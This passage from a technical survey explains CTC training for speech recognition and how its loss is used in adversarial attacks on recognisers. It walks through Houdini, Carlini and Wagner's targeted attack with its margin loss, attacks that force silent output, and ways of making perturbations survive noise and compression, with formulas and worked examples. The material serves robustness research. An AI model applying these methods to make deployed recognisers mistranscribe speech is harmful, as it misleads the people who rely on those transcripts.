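The sum now includes alignments with wildcards. An alignment uses $n_1$ wildcards in place of labels and $n_2$ for extra sounds, and the negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ penalise these two uses. In one version, $w_1$ starts at −25, which multiplies an alignment's probability by about $10^{-11}$, so wildcards have almost no effect. Its magnitude shrinks by 22.5% after every pass through the training data. By the tenth pass, $w_1$ is about −2.5 and the factor is 0.08.

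Earlier versions of the method could skip only whole words. If the transcript contains "colour" but the audio has no evidence for the *u*, skipping the word also discards the evidence for the other five letters. A wildcard for each label lets training skip only the *u*.

Kumar and colleagues tested the methods on 25 tasks in 19 languages:

| Training method | Average WER | Tasks on which it beat CTC |
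|---|---|---|
| CTC | 30.56% | – |
| Wildcards for whole words, published settings | 29.54% | 14 |
| Wildcards for single labels | 27.97% | 25 |
| Both kinds, relaxed as the network grows more certain | 27.67% | 25 |

The combined method removed 9.45% of CTC's errors on average. The gain ranged from 18% for Greek to less than 1% for one of the two Telugu tasks. On two of the three speech collections, wildcards for whole words did slightly worse than CTC on average, so letting training skip parts of the transcript does not help by itself.

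To find out where the networks used the wildcards, Kumar and colleagues obtained three more transcriptions of recordings in nine Indian languages and calculated the probability that an alignment would skip each character. With ordinary CTC, this probability was 0.221 for characters on which the transcribers disagreed and 0.020 for those on which they agreed. With the combined method, it was 0.301 and 0.022. An ordinary CTC network's probabilities therefore already contain some information about which characters are doubtful, and training with wildcards strengthens that information without making the network much less certain about the other characters.

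## How is the CTC loss used to make a recogniser hear chosen words?

An attacker who wants a recogniser to output a chosen sentence has to know which small changes to the audio bring the output closer to that sentence. The transcript alone doesn't show this, because it can stay the same while the network's probabilities change. In the three-frame example, the network gives *a* a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3 in the first frame, and greedy decoding outputs "ab". If added noise changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the output is still "ab". It changes to "b" only when the blank becomes more probable than *a*.

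A count of wrong letters or words is therefore constant almost everywhere and changes only in sudden jumps. Its gradient is zero where the count is constant and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent can't use it. Beam search has the same problem because it also ends by picking one transcript from a list.

### Houdini

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, got round this by multiplying the error rate by a factor that does change smoothly with the audio:

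$$L_H = P\big(\gamma > g(y) - g(\hat y)\big) \cdot \ell(\hat y, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct transcript, $\hat y$ is the recogniser's output, and $\ell$ is the WER between them. The network's scores for the two transcripts are $g(y)$ and $g(\hat y)$, and $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Suppose the output has a WER of 40%. If both transcripts have the same score, the factor is 0.5 and the loss is 0.2. If the correct transcript scores 2 lower, the factor is 0.98 and the loss is 0.39. An attacker can follow the gradient of the scores even while the WER stays at 40%.

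Cisse and colleagues trained a recogniser similar to Deep Speech 2 with CTC, then attacked it with Houdini. The attack also relied on CTC, because they computed each score with the forward algorithm.

*Houdini: Fooling Deep Structured Prediction Models* first tested untargeted attacks on the 2,620 recordings in LibriSpeech's cleaner test set. It compared noise made with the Houdini loss to noise that raised the CTC loss of the correct transcript. Without an attack, the recogniser's word error rate was 12%. At the lowest of four noise levels, the CTC noise raised it to 20% and the Houdini noise to about 46%. Houdini also raised it more at the other three levels.

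A likely reason is that the CTC loss can grow without many words going wrong. If one letter of the correct transcript becomes almost impossible, the whole transcript becomes improbable, and lowering that letter's probability further keeps raising the loss. The word error rate (WER) rises only when more words change.

In a listening test, about 100 people could tell the altered recordings from the originals in 53.73% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Cisse and colleagues also played a few of the altered recordings to Google's voice application on a phone, and it made many more mistakes than on the originals.

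Targeted attacks were less successful. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier" and the output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the speech, the attack caused transcription errors, but the output did not necessarily resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks were much harder against speech recognisers than against the image systems they also tested.

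### A smooth score for any sentence

The CTC loss measures how far a recogniser's output is from any chosen sentence. Hannun notes that the loss is differentiable because it consists of sums and products of the frame probabilities. Softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, so even a sentence that nobody spoke has some probability, and an attacker can use the gradient to increase it. In slides on their attack, Carlini and Wagner call the CTC loss a "differentiable measure of distance" between the network's output and the target phrase.

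The target must still fit into the recording, just as a training transcript must.

Suppose an attacker wants the three-frame example to produce "b" instead of "ab". Six alignments do this:

| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| bbb | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.018 |
| bb∅ | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.009 |
| ∅bb | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.054 |
| b∅∅ | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.012 |
| ∅b∅ | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.027 |
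| ∅∅b | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.072 |

They add up to 0.192, so the loss is 1.650, compared with 0.759 for "ab". The gradient with respect to the scores is again the network's probability minus the soft alignment, except that the soft alignment now belongs to the attacker's sentence:

| Frame | a | b | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +0.30 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| 3 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

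The attack moves against the gradient. In frame 1 it lowers *a* and raises the blank almost five times as strongly as it raises *b*, because alignments that begin with a blank make up 80% of the total probability of "b". The attack therefore starts by removing the *a*, and the *b* that the speaker said in frame 3 can stay.

Subtracting the whole gradient from the scores once is enough here. It raises the probability of "b" to 0.376 and lowers that of "ab" to 0.339. Greedy decoding now picks ∅∅b, so it also outputs "b".

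Li and Wang (2019), in *Reinterpreting CTC Training as Iterative Fitting*, describe CTC training as repeatedly fitting the network's output to provisional frame labels. In an attack, these labels come from a false transcript, and the attacker changes the audio so that the network's output fits them. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) notes that the CTC loss lets an attacker work on individual characters at each moment of a recording.

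A real attacker can change the scores only by changing the audio samples. The gradient has to pass back through the network and the frequency summaries to the samples, and changing one sample alters many scores at once, so an attack on real audio takes many steps.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

What Carlini and Wagner wanted was the quietest perturbation that made the output match the target exactly. Since the output comes from a search, they replaced the requirement of an exact match with a penalty. Writing $y^*$ for the target, their attack is

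$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta,\, y^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The first term is the energy of the perturbation. The constant $c$ sets the weight on reaching the target relative to keeping the noise quiet. The altered samples must also stay within the range of a 16-bit recording.

Carlini and Wagner used the limit $\tau$ because they measured loudness by the highest peak, which is hard to minimise directly. Its slope is zero for every sample but the loudest, and lowering that sample makes another one the loudest, so the optimisation tends to oscillate. They therefore minimised the energy and started with a generous limit on the peak. Each time the attack found a solution, they lowered the limit and continued until they could find no further solution.

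Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, using the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice. For each recording, they chose ten wrong transcripts at random, excluding any too long to fit the recording. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The average distortion was −31 dB, meaning the peak amplitude of the added noise was about one thirty-fifth that of the speech.

In one demonstration, DeepSpeech transcribed a recording as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table". After the attack, it transcribed the altered recording as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a passage more than three times as long.

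The attack has no fixed limit on loudness and can add as much noise as a target requires, so the range of distortions is more informative than the 100% success rate. The middle 95% of distortions ran from −45 dB, where the noise's peak is less than a hundredth of the speech's, to −15 dB, where it is more than a sixth.

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) makes the same point about the missing limit and uses the SNR to judge such attacks. It also reports Carlini and Wagner's results as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB, although Carlini and Wagner compared peaks rather than energies.

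Longer target phrases required louder noise, about 0.1 dB more for each extra character. At that rate, forty more characters would add 4 dB, making the noise's peak nearly 60% higher. Longer recordings were easier to attack. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel, though Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical confidence.

Each attack ran for up to 5,000 steps and took about an hour on one graphics processor. Running ten at once reduced this to a few minutes each.

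### Why the CTC loss wastes noise

The recogniser can output the target long before the loss reaches zero, where the target would have all the probability. With an exact search, a loss below 0.693 is enough, since the target then has more than half of the probability and no other transcript can be more likely. A much smaller probability can also be enough if the rest is spread over many transcripts. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the recogniser produced the target once the loss fell below 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

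The attack continues past that point. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a recogniser that outputs "ABCX" when the target is "ABCD". Only the X needs to change, but the CTC loss also falls when the A becomes more certain. The same happens in the small example. In frame 3, *b* was the most probable symbol from the start, but its gradient is still −0.14 after the first step, compared with −0.15 before. On real audio, strengthening a letter that is already right adds unnecessary noise.

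Carlini and Wagner had met this problem in their earlier attack on image classifiers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they compared seven objectives and reported a threefold difference between the best and the worst, which they said was cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. But in their own averages for handwritten digits, cross-entropy needed changes only about a quarter larger than the best objective did. Some of the other objectives failed on many images.

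The best objective was a margin loss, which compares the target label with its strongest rival. To use it on speech, one must know which label each frame should have. Write $\pi_t$ for the desired label in frame $t$. The loss for that frame is

$$\ell_t = \max\Big(\max_{k \neq \pi_t} p_t(k) - p_t(\pi_t),\; 0\Big)$$

The loss is positive while another label scores higher than the desired one, and zero once the desired label scores highest. Carlini and Wagner's paper and its published workshop version both print the two terms in the wrong order, which would make the loss positive when the attack has succeeded and zero when it has not. Their explanation in words matches the order above, as does the formula in their image paper. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, also uses the order above and explains that its benefit is that once the target label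 scores highest, the loss is zero and the optimiser works only on making the change smaller.

For the alignment ∅∅b in the small example, the margin loss is 0.3 in frame 1, where *a* leads the blank by 0.6 to 0.3. It is zero in frames 2 and 3 because the blank already leads in frame 2 and *b* in frame 3. The attacker therefore has to change only frame 1, whereas the CTC loss also drives changes in the other two.

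A poor choice of alignment would remove this advantage. To get "b" using the alignment b∅∅, the attacker would have to raise *b* from 0.1 past 0.6 in frame 1 and also remove the real *b* from frame 3. A real recording has too many possible alignments to try them all, so Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two stages. They first used the CTC loss to produce a working adversarial example, and took the most probable label in each of its frames as the alignment. They then kept that alignment fixed and reduced the noise with the margin loss.

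The second stage also gave each frame its own constant $c_t$:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_t c_t\, \ell_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

Some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant has to be large enough for the hardest one, so the attack is stronger than necessary for the rest.

The average distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB, which cut the noise's peak by more than half. But Carlini and Wagner guarantee that these quieter examples will work only if the recogniser uses greedy decoding. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence without matching the target exactly.

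The most probable symbols in each frame can spell one phrase while another phrase has a higher total probability across its alignments. Suppose the attacker changes only frame 1, so that the blank has 0.46, *a* has 0.44 and *b* has 0.10. Greedy decoding picks ∅∅b and outputs "b". Summed over all alignments, "b" has a probability of 0.274 and "ab" has 0.386, so a search that sums alignments still returns "ab". Some of the 7 dB therefore came from requiring the attack to work only against greedy decoding.

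### Fast text, music and silence

Carlini and Wagner also tried some unusual targets and source recordings:

| Source | Target | Average distortion | Noise peak relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Random sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| Speech | Random sentence, margin loss | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| Speech | 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| Classical music | Sentence from Common Voice | −20 dB | 1/10 |
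| Speech | Nothing | Below −45 dB | Less than 1/177 |

DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 characters a second. A target at this rate has only one alignment, with a letter or space in every frame, so the attack can use the margin loss from the start. A target with a double letter cannot reach this rate because it needs a blank between the two letters.

This was the loudest attack of the five. A CTC network normally outputs blank in most frames, but this attack has to make a character more likely than blank in every frame. Carlini and Wagner did not test how much of the extra noise came from overriding the blanks and how much from the number of characters.

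The music clips were five seconds long and contained no speech. The attack took 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 and needed noise with a peak about three and a half times as high as in the first test on speech. The network already classifies few sounds in music as letters, so the attacker must create nearly all the sounds for the chosen words.

The easiest target was silence, where the attack makes DeepSpeech output nothing although a person can still hear the sentence. Using the CTC loss with an empty target is enough. An empty transcript has only one alignment, the blank in every frame, so its probability in the small example is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036.

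Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results by also accepting spaces. Their loss asks only that either the blank or the space lead in each frame:

$$\ell_{\text{silence}} = \sum_t \max\Big(\max_{k \notin \{\varnothing,\, \text{space}\}} p_t(k) - \max_{k \in \{\varnothing,\, \text{space}\}} p_t(k),\; 0\Big)$$

The paper prints this difference with the wrong sign as well.

The peaky behaviour of CTC networks may explain why an attacker needs only a small perturbation to make a recogniser transcribe speech as silence. The blank is already the most probable label in most frames, and the loss in those frames is zero before the attack begins. The attacker only has to remove the brief spikes for letters, and doesn't have to place new letters or find an alignment for them.

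Training may also make the spikes easy to remove. Zeyer and colleagues note that silent frames are common in real recordings, which strengthens the network's preference for the blank more than the number of alignments alone would. Li and Wang observe that a network with such narrow spikes predicts a letter only under strict conditions. They were studying how well networks generalise, not attacks, but a letter that depends on strict conditions should also be easier to erase. None of these studies compared how hard it is to silence a peaky network and a smoother one.

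Making a recogniser output nothing can require changing more frames than making it output text. In the small example, the attacker has to change only frame 1 to get "b", because removing one letter from "ab" leaves "b", but has to change frames 1 and 3 to get an empty transcript. Carlini and Wagner use the same idea to explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so an attacker can erase the unwanted ones and keep a sequence close to the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create more of the letters from scratch.

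*Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a different way to silence a recogniser that has an attention decoder. A short burst of sound placed before the speech makes Whisper output its end-of-text marker as the first token, so the decoder stops before it transcribes any speech. A CTC recogniser has no such marker, so the attacker has to suppress the letters wherever they occur.

### Why one step is not enough

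Attacks on images can work in a single step. The fast gradient sign method moves every input value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its slope:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y^*)\big)$$

If the CTC loss were nearly linear along the single-step direction, a long enough step would reach the target. Carlini and Wagner compared this direction with the one leading to an adversarial example they had already found. The loss fell faster at first along the single-step direction, but it soon levelled off and never became low enough. It fell more slowly at first along the other direction, which eventually reached the target.

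They blame the non-linear way the frequency summaries are calculated and the many rounds of the recurrent network. The CTC loss probably adds to the difficulty. At the start of an attack, the soft alignment for an unrelated sentence spreads each letter over many frames, because the audio contains little evidence of where the letter belongs. The positions become clear only as the letters begin to appear, and by then the first gradient is out of date.

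A single step can still produce untargeted errors, since almost any disturbance of the spikes is enough. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) applied this method to the CTC part of a recogniser and attacked the attention decoder through short windows of its output. These attacks raised the word error rate to as much as 90%. Carlini and Wagner found that iterative attacks could cause such errors with less noise.

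### How easily the effect disappears

An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just beyond the point where the transcript changes. In the example with 0.46 for the blank and 0.44 for *a*, shifting either probability by 0.03 can bring the *a* back. Carlini and Wagner found that adding faint random noise to their adversarial examples destroyed the target transcript, even at levels that left the transcripts of ordinary recordings unchanged.

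Rounding can have the same effect. The optimiser works with fractional sample values, but an audio file stores whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner mention in their slides that they had to add random noise while constructing the examples so that they would still work when stored in 16 bits.

An attacker can buy more reliability with louder noise. Instead of minimising the loss for one exact waveform, one can minimise its average over many random disturbances $\sigma$:

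$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[L_{\text{CTC}}(x + \delta + \sigma,\, y^*)\big]$$

Carlini and Wagner used this approach to make an example that withstood random noise at −30 dB. The perturbation became about 10 dB louder, so its peak was roughly three times as high.

For the adversarial examples to survive MP3 compression, the added noise had to be about 15 dB louder. Compression has no convenient gradient, so the attack computed the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged. This made each step slightly wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. None of the examples in the paper worked after being played through a loudspeaker.

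### What CTC contributes to the attack

Carlini and Wagner took most of their attack method from their work on images. The penalty, the gradient with respect to the input and the margin loss would work on any end-to-end differentiable network. In their slides, they describe putting the CTC loss into the image attack as "the only necessary change". *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* describes the attack as designed specifically against CTC models, which is true of the CTC loss but not of most of the method.

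An attack on an attention decoder replaces the CTC loss with cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{att}} = -\sum_{u} \ln P(y^*_u \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{u-1},\, x+\delta)$$

An attack on an attention recogniser can use the cross-entropy loss, which sums the negative log-probability the decoder assigns to each token of the target, given the target's earlier tokens. This loss needs no alignments or blank token. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues used it to attack an attention recogniser and succeeded with every full-sentence target. Making a recogniser output chosen words therefore doesn't require CTC.

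An attacker can compute a target sentence's CTC score and still struggle to make the recogniser output that sentence. Cisse and colleagues could score any sentence with the forward algorithm, and their gradient raised the target's score while lowering that of the current output, but their Houdini attack had trouble with distant targets. Carlini and Wagner attribute their own success to strong iterative optimisation. The two groups used different recognisers, losses and optimisers, so their results do not show how much each difference mattered.

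CTC lets an attacker target a phrase without deciding when each false letter should occur. Because the loss sums over alignments, the optimiser can settle on positions that suit the existing sounds. Carlini and Wagner needed the CTC loss even for their improved attack, since its margin loss could not start without an alignment. Attention decoders also align text with audio, but they do so through attention weights.

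Later work has kept the method and matched the loss to the recogniser. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) still minimises the perturbation's energy plus the CTC loss on DeepSpeech, to study whether a speaker recognition system also attributes the altered recordings to a different person. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) writes Carlini and Wagner's objective with a general transcription loss in place of CTC.

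An untargeted attack can turn the CTC loss around. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) looks for the perturbation that makes the correct transcript $y$ as improbable as possible without exceeding a noise limit $\epsilon$, which it sets through the SNR:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The same work also uses a text-free attack, which maximises the average squared difference between the encoder's final vectors for the altered and original recordings. It can disturb a self-supervised encoder whatever output layer follows, but it cannot target a particular sentence.

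CTC's independence assumption may hinder an attacker. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) credits it with protecting a CTC model from noise placed before the speech.

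## Are CTC recognisers easier to fool than other kinds?

Carlini and Wagner attacked a CTC recogniser, while Qin and colleagues attacked one with an attention decoder. Their results do not show which kind is easier to fool, because the recognisers also differed in their encoders and training data. A fair test would change only the output layer. In the few tests that come close, targeted attacks usually worked better on CTC. Untargeted attacks showed no consistent difference between the two kinds, and some attacks work very well on attention decoders but hardly at all on CTC.

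### One encoder with two outputs

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) used two public recognisers, each trained with both a CTC loss and an attention loss. One had a Transformer encoder and the other an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. They attacked each encoder separately with a CTC head and with an attention decoder. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 5,000 steps on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. They also tried an untargeted "genetic" attack, which uses no gradients. It makes many altered copies of a recording, keeps those that do the most damage and varies them further.

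| Recogniser | WER, no attack | Targeted success | SNR | WER, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.02% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.49% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.15% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.27% |
| Transformer, attention | 4.11% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.60% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.88% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, CTC | 2.85% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.08% |

With the LSTM, the attack failed more often on the attention decoder than on the CTC version and needed about eight times as much noise energy. That noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB, is easy to hear. Olivier and Raj put the limit of acceptable noise at roughly 20 dB. With the Transformer, the attack succeeded every time on both versions and needed only about twice as much noise energy on the attention decoder.

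The encoder made a bigger difference than the output layer. Among the CTC systems alone, the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 23 dB for the LSTM to 40 dB for the Transformer.

Olivier and Raj also ran an untargeted attack with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly changes the audio to raise the loss of the correct transcript, and scales the noise back whenever it exceeds a limit. The CTC versions generally made more errors than the attention versions. The Transformer encoders were more resistant than the LSTMs, the reverse of the result for the targeted attack. Olivier and Raj could not explain this reversal.

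Attention decoders may not be safer than CTC. A decoder adds many layers between the audio and the output, and the extra depth can make gradients less useful to an attacker even though effective perturbations still exist. This is known as gradient obfuscation. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is good at getting round such problems, succeeded every time on a Transformer with an attention decoder.

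The genetic attack does not use gradients, so hiding them cannot hinder it, and its results give this warning some support. It raised the WER by 18.1 and 14.8 percentage points for the two CTC versions and by 20.5 and 17.5 points for the attention versions, so CTC was slightly harder to disturb. But the differences are small, and the attack was weak even with fairly loud noise (an average SNR of 20 dB).

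### When both outputs vote

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, found a much larger gap. They started with a public recogniser whose CTC head and attention decoder shared a conformer encoder, a Transformer variant with added convolution layers. They trained versions of it further on about 260,000 recordings of American and Indian English, some with only the CTC loss, some with only the attention loss and some with a weighted sum of the two.

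The attack used targeted projected gradient descent with the same noise limit for every version. The table gives the word error rate against the attacker's target, so a low figure means the attack worked. The CTC weight is the share of the training objective given to the CTC loss.

| Output used | CTC weight | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC alone | 1.0 | 37.53% | 15.19% | 7.14% |
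| Both | 0.7 | 76.64% | 53.91% | 36.99% |
| Both | 0.5 | 61.55% | 37.49% | 20.40% |
| Both | 0.3 | 59.87% | 35.21% | 19.22% |
| Decoder alone | 0 | 93.35% | 72.31% | 49.79% |
| Decoder, trained with CTC | 0.7 | 97.06% | 82.45% | 60.56% |
| Decoder, trained with CTC | 0.5 | 99.95% | 81.29% | 63.29% |
| Decoder, trained with CTC | 0.3 | 96.80% | 79.36% | 60.15% |

After 2,000 attack steps, the CTC recogniser's output almost exactly matched the attacker's target, while the decoder still got about half of the target wrong. Combining the two outputs was less resistant than using the decoder alone. The most resistant of these versions trained the encoder with both losses but transcribed with only the decoder. Adding accent classification as a third training task raised the best figure from 63.29% to 67.04%.

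To see how the CTC head can sway a joint decision, suppose that the recogniser combines the two scores as logarithms:

$$\text{score}(y) = \lambda \ln P_{\text{CTC}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) \ln P_{\text{att}}(y \mid x)$$

Let the CTC weight $\lambda$ be 0.3. If the decoder gives the spoken sentence a probability of 0.9 and the attacker's sentence 0.001, the spoken sentence leads by 0.7 × ln 900, or 4.76. If the attacked CTC head then gives the attacker's sentence a probability close to 1 and the spoken sentence $e^{-20}$, the attacker's sentence gains 0.3 × 20, or 6, and wins. With less extreme CTC probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, it would gain only 1.35 and lose. A probability near zero has a very large negative logarithm, so a sentence with a very low CTC probability can lose even when the decoder gives it a much higher probability than the alternative.

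The joint recogniser became easier to fool as the CTC weight fell from 0.7 to 0.3, with the target WER dropping from 36.99% to 19.22%. The explanation above would, on its own, predict the opposite. Das and Chau take this as evidence that even a lightly trained CTC head with little weight in decoding can override the decoder. The pattern is hard to interpret because they changed the weight in training and decoding together, and trained only one model per weight.

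Another possibility is that the CTC loss gives the attacker a better gradient. Das and Chau's attack gave the CTC and decoder losses the same weights that the recogniser gave the two heads, so dropping the CTC head also removed its loss from the attack. An attacker with the full model could still use the CTC loss to alter the shared encoder's output, then finish with the decoder's loss. Das and Chau did not report such an attack, so the figures of 60% to 63% may overstate the benefit of dropping the CTC head.

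### Do peaky outputs explain the gap?

Das and Chau suggest that peaky behaviour makes CTC recognisers easier to fool because it lets an attacker induce overconfident scores in the CTC head. They did not test this, and left ways of making CTC less peaky to future work. Nobody seems to have published a direct test since.

The explanation is plausible for a joint decision, where the size of the CTC score matters. It is less convincing for a CTC head on its own, because greedy decoding depends only on which label leads in each frame. If the correct label has a probability of 0.985 and a rival has 0.015, the attacker has to close a gap of about 4.2 between their logits. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is about 0.4. Confidence should therefore make the attack harder, unless a peaky network's logits also change faster when the audio changes.

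A CTC recogniser's peaky output is mostly blanks, which may make it easy to silence. The blanks could also help an attacker make it transcribe a short false sentence, since that needs only a few new spikes.

A simple experiment could separate confidence from the other effects by dividing all of the CTC head's scores by a constant, say 3, before the softmax. In the two-label example, this lowers the leading probability from 0.985 to about 0.80. The same label still leads in every frame, so greedy transcripts from the CTC head alone stay the same, and so does the set of perturbations that can fool it. If a joint recogniser became harder to attack after this change, overconfident CTC scores in the joint decision would be a likely cause of its vulnerability. If the CTC head alone became harder to attack, the change must have affected the attacker's search.

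A fuller test would train the same encoder on the same data with ordinary CTC and with less peaky versions, such as the SR-CTC and CR-CTC losses that Yao and colleagues compared. It would then search for the quietest noise that produces each target transcription, until more steps no longer help. The recognisers should also be equally accurate on unaltered speech, because SR-CTC and CR-CTC both reduce errors, and greater accuracy could otherwise explain any gain in resistance.

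### Other possible causes

In the existing comparisons, the CTC recognisers were less accurate than the attention-based ones even without an attack. Das and Chau's CTC recogniser had a WER of 20.85%, compared with 16.62% for the attention decoder, and Olivier and Raj's models differed in the same direction. A smaller change to the audio may be enough to cause an error in a recogniser that is often unsure of the right word.

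The gap between the CTC head and the attention decoder might also have been smaller with ordinary English targets. Das and Chau used mock Latin so that the targets would share few words with the real transcripts. An attention decoder learns which English words tend to follow each other, so it should resist Latin more than a CTC head does. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* offers some evidence for this. Its attack on an attention recogniser needed noise with a peak about four times as high for a Latin phrase as for "thank you", and still succeeded slightly less often.

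A language model could also narrow the gap by making CTC recognisers harder to fool. Neither Das and Chau nor Olivier and Raj used an external one, and Das and Chau ran the attack with greedy decoding. Many practical CTC systems search with a language model, which would give mock Latin a very low score. However, attackers could include the language model in their attack or choose more natural targets, so its protection might be small.

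The comparison also depends on the number of steps. Between 1,500 and 2,000 steps, the decoder's WER against the target fell from 57.57% to 49.79%, so the attack was still making progress when it stopped. The WER for CTC fell only from 8.99% to 7.14%, because there was little left to gain. The attack was clearly faster against CTC, but these results don't show how much of the gap would remain after more steps.

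An attack designed for one kind of output may need changes for another. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found it hard to fool Whisper with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and especially hard to make it produce the first token of the target. When they gave that token twice the weight in the loss, the attack succeeded on between 53% and 100% of recordings, depending on the Whisper model. Without this change, Whisper would have looked much more resistant than it was. They tested only 17 recordings per model, so the differences between models are uncertain.

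### When any error will do

Untargeted attacks do not give CTC the same disadvantage. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, attacked a range of recognisers with noise at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB, made separately for each recording. They measured how many percentage points the attack added to the WER:

| Recogniser | Output | WER, no attack | Added by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
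| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 9.7% | 31.1 |
| HuBERT XL | CTC | 8.4% | 36.8 |
| Whisper large-v2 | Attention | 8.0% | 53.6 |
| Canary 1B | Attention | 6.0% | 61.7 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | Transducer | 5.9% | 69.1 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | CTC | 6.0% | 71.2 |
| Whisper base | Attention | 9.6% | 88.5 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that CTC models resist adversarial attacks better than attention models, but the most resistant CTC recognisers they tested all had self-supervised encoders. Parakeet CTC, which is not in the wav2vec or HuBERT families, did worse than every other recogniser in the table except Whisper base. Wav2vec 2.0 and Parakeet CTC differ by 40 points, so resistance probably depends more on encoders and training than on the CTC loss. Self-supervised pretraining did not protect wav2vec 2.0 from Olivier and Raj's targeted attack, which succeeded every time.

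A newer comparison found less protection even against untargeted attacks. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, attacked two CTC models and two Whisper models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech, with noise at 27 dB. The averages over the three languages are:

| Recogniser | Output | WER, no attack | WER, attack | CER, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 27.9% | 114.7% | 61.5% |
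| MMS-1B | CTC | 22.3% | 137.4% | 71.7% |
| Whisper medium | Attention | 25.3% | 143.4% | 85.0% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | Attention | 22.5% | 148.3% | 82.5% |

All four recognisers became useless under attack, though CTC did somewhat better, especially on the character error rate (CER). Nafez and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of error the recognisers make. An attack can make Whisper repeat itself endlessly or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In their example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching.

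CTC errors mostly stay close to the damaged sounds, but they can still produce a very high WER by splitting words. In one Polish example, "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte". All three words were wrong and two extra ones were added, so the WER is 167%, although only about a third of the characters changed. A reader who knows the language might guess parts of the original from such a transcript, whereas the subtitle credit contains no trace of the speech and no sign of an error.

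Despite this difference in the errors, CTC does not always resist attacks better. After adversarial training, in which the recogniser learns from attacked recordings, Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 had similar word error rates under white-box attacks. The rates were 57.0% and 54.1% respectively in Polish, and 57.8% and 61.6% in Portuguese.

An attacker can also choose which loss to use against a recogniser with both CTC and attention outputs. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* compared the two losses in a single-step attack on two synthetic sentences. Noise computed from the CTC loss caused character error rates of 41.3% and 36.4%, while noise computed from the attention decoder's loss caused 54.3% and 50.0%. The attention loss was more effective here, the opposite of what Das and Chau's results would suggest. However, two sentences are very little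 evidence, and the attention attack used settings chosen for each sentence.

The same experiments tested whether a CTC vote protects against noise made with the attention loss. On recorded TED talks, giving CTC half of the vote lowered the CER from 90.7% to 86.1% but barely changed the WER (89.1% without CTC, 89.9% with it). The CTC vote did harm in Das and Chau's experiments, but that attack also targeted the CTC head.

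### One noise for every recording

The attacks described so far tailor the noise to each recording. In a universal attack, the attacker looks for a single noise that works on any recording, including ones they have never heard. This is more practical for live speech because the attacker can prepare the noise in advance.

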